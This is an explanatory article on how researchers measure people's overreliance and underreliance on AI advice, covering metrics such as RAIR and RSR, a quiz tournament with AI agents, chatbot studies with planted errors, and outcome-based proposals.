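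The explanations may not account for all of the improvement. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and another experiment in the paper found that a 10-second pause when trust was high improved decisions without any explanation. The analysis also compares moments of low trust, and the explanations could affect who had such moments later. Finally, a chatbot would need to estimate how much its user trusts it, and the researchers' attempts to infer this from earlier interactions were not very successful.

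### People with no answer of their own

Someone who has never heard of a museum has no first answer about its ticket price. An experimenter can ask for a guess, but people have little reason to stick to it. Letting them say "don't know" and reporting those cases separately is better. If the experimenter codes "don't know" as wrong, adopting right advice will raise RAIR, but adopting wrong advice won't affect RSR, because there was no right answer to give up.

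In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents built on language models. For some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two agents to pick would have scored 77.6%.

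Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to correct a wrong one. But in 50.7% of cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in the one it had. Teams then took an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases.

So in about 13% of all decisions, a team with no confident answer took a wrong one from the AI. The 1.7% figure covers less than 1% of all decisions, so it leaves out nearly all of these cases. Taking the AI's answer wasn't necessarily a bad decision, because an answer with a 73% chance of being right is usually better than a guess. But these cases show that a low overreliance rate doesn't mean people rarely end up with the AI's mistakes.

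Teams were much worse at using right advice when one agent repeated their own wrong answer, failing to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. They also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or used similar words to the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Explanations that cited evidence from the question were more likely to be right and to persuade people, but the study didn't vary the explanations experimentally.

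#### Delegating before seeing an answer

On other questions, an agent could answer for the team without showing its answer first. Teams could stop this by muting the agent for the rest of the game. When a team decides whether to mute an agent, it has no advice to accept or reject, so agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR are undefined. Gor and colleagues instead estimated how many points each team would have earned if it had muted its agents at other times.

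Eight of the nine teams did better than they would have by never muting, and they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Teams overrelied in 73% of cases by muting a poor agent too late, and underrelied in 18% by muting a useful one too early. The estimates are uncertain because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if the agent hadn't answered first.

### Four claims, one of them false

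When a reply contains several claims, an experimenter can score each one separately. Suppose the tourist wrote down their beliefs before asking the chatbot and a plan for the afternoon afterwards.

| Claim in the reply | True? | First belief | Final plan | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens on Mondays | yes | opens on Mondays | opens on Mondays | neither ratio |
| Closes at 6 pm | yes | 5 pm | 6 pm | RAIR |
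| Costs £12 | no | none | £12 | neither ratio |
| Ten minutes from the station | yes | none | left out | neither ratio |

The tourist's plan agrees with three of the four claims, and they switched in the only disagreement. RAIR is 1/1, and RSR is undefined because it is 0/0. The tourist's one mistake counts toward neither ratio. The share of false claims they kept, which is 1/1, is a better measure of overreliance here. The share of true claims they kept is 2/3, but leaving out the walking time isn't necessarily underreliance, because they may not have needed it.

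Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a measure of this kind in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They had 77 people work with a chatbot instructed to give plausible false information. The tasks included summarising a scientific article, with 11 planted errors, and planning a trip to Copenhagen, with 20. They divided the number of errors left in a participant's final text by the number planted.

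This score doesn't require people's first answers, but it depends on how much they ask and write. Someone who sees five of the 20 errors and keeps them all scores 0.25, the same as a much more careful person who sees all 20 and rejects 15. Dividing by the number of errors each person saw would distinguish the two. The score also ignores true claims, so a person could get a perfect score by distrusting everything. Reporting the share of relevant true claims that people used would reveal this.

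Experimenters who count claims may want to give serious errors more weight, since a wrong opening day could ruin the trip, while the wrong ticket price costs the tourist £6. The analysis also needs to account for the fact that claims in one reply, like repeated decisions by one person, are not independent.

#### Signs of overreliance during the conversation

Liu and colleagues also recorded mouse and keyboard activity. On the trip-planning task, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. On two of the tasks, people with low overreliance often spent time reading the instructions at the start.

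These patterns could warn of overreliance in ordinary use, when nobody has planted errors and checked for them. But they are only correlations. The researchers sorted short stretches of activity into 154 groups and studied the 18 most strongly linked to high or low scores. Copying is also sensible when the reply is correct.

### Questions with no correct answer

If the tourist asks whether to visit the museum or spend the afternoon with a friend, there may be no correct answer. An experimenter can still calculate the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, as well as weight of advice if the tourist rates how strongly they prefer one option before and after reading the reply. Accuracy, RAIR and RSR are undefined without a correct answer. The experimenter can therefore measure how much the advice influenced the tourist, but not whether the tourist relied on it too much.

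*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* instead asked 121 people which advisers they would want. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each one:

- One recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values.
- One recommended the same option for different reasons.
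- One used the person's values to argue for the opposite option.

People chose the third adviser 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. The researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking what the person would do, so the "opposite" option may sometimes have been the one the person preferred. The result therefore doesn't establish that people like advisers who share their values but challenge their decisions. Recording a first answer would have helped to settle this, so first answers are useful even when there is no correct answer.

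The study also asked people to imagine using the advisers for new tasks. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about drafting a message and 38% of choices about letting an AI act for them. These figures measure willingness to delegate, which can differ from what people do with a real task.

### Measuring more than single decisions

Ibrahim and colleagues make three proposals for measuring overreliance on language models. The first is to measure how much of the model's output people adopt and how this changes during a conversation. For example, researchers could count the edits between the chatbot's text and the user's final text, or compare the meanings of the sentences in the two texts. This would capture partial use of a reply, which a yes-or-no measure misses.

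But such measures show how much text people adopted, not whether they should have. If the tourist copies the whole reply but corrects £12 to £18, the two texts differ by only one character, even though the tourist has caught the only mistake. Researchers would still have to check the claims themselves.

Following the whole conversation could also reveal influence that researchers would miss by only asking users for an answer before a single reply. If a chatbot suggested that a tourist visit a museum, asking the tourist about its opening hours just before the next reply would be too late to detect the chatbot's influence on the choice of museum. An experimenter could instead ask for the tourist's plan before the conversation begins and again after each reply.

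The second proposal is to judge reliance by whether users achieve their goals. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest counting people as overreliant if they rely on the model and don't achieve their goal. For underreliance, they also require that relying on the model would have achieved the goal. Their definition of overreliance has no such requirement, so it includes people who would have failed anyway. For example, if a burst pipe closes a museum, a tourist who followed good advice to go there counts as overreliant. Randomly assigning people to plan with or without the chatbot would show how many failures it caused, but not which individuals overrelied.

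Outcomes are most useful for personal advice, where researchers could ask people weeks later whether they achieved their goals or how they felt. Researchers would need the comparison group here too, since people's lives change for many reasons besides a chatbot's advice.

The third proposal is to record other behaviour alongside reliance, such as whether people click on sources, ask follow-up questions or learn anything. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 83% of people without explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. The groups did not differ significantly in their use of right and wrong verdicts, so reliance rates alone would not have shown this drop in checking.

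Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest comparing how often people rely on a model with how often it is correct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) similarly multiplies how often people rely on confidently worded answers by how often the model is confident but wrong. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for a small Llama model. This helps compare models' risks, but it assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong. The calculation would therefore miss the improvement if an explanation helped people spot wrong answers.
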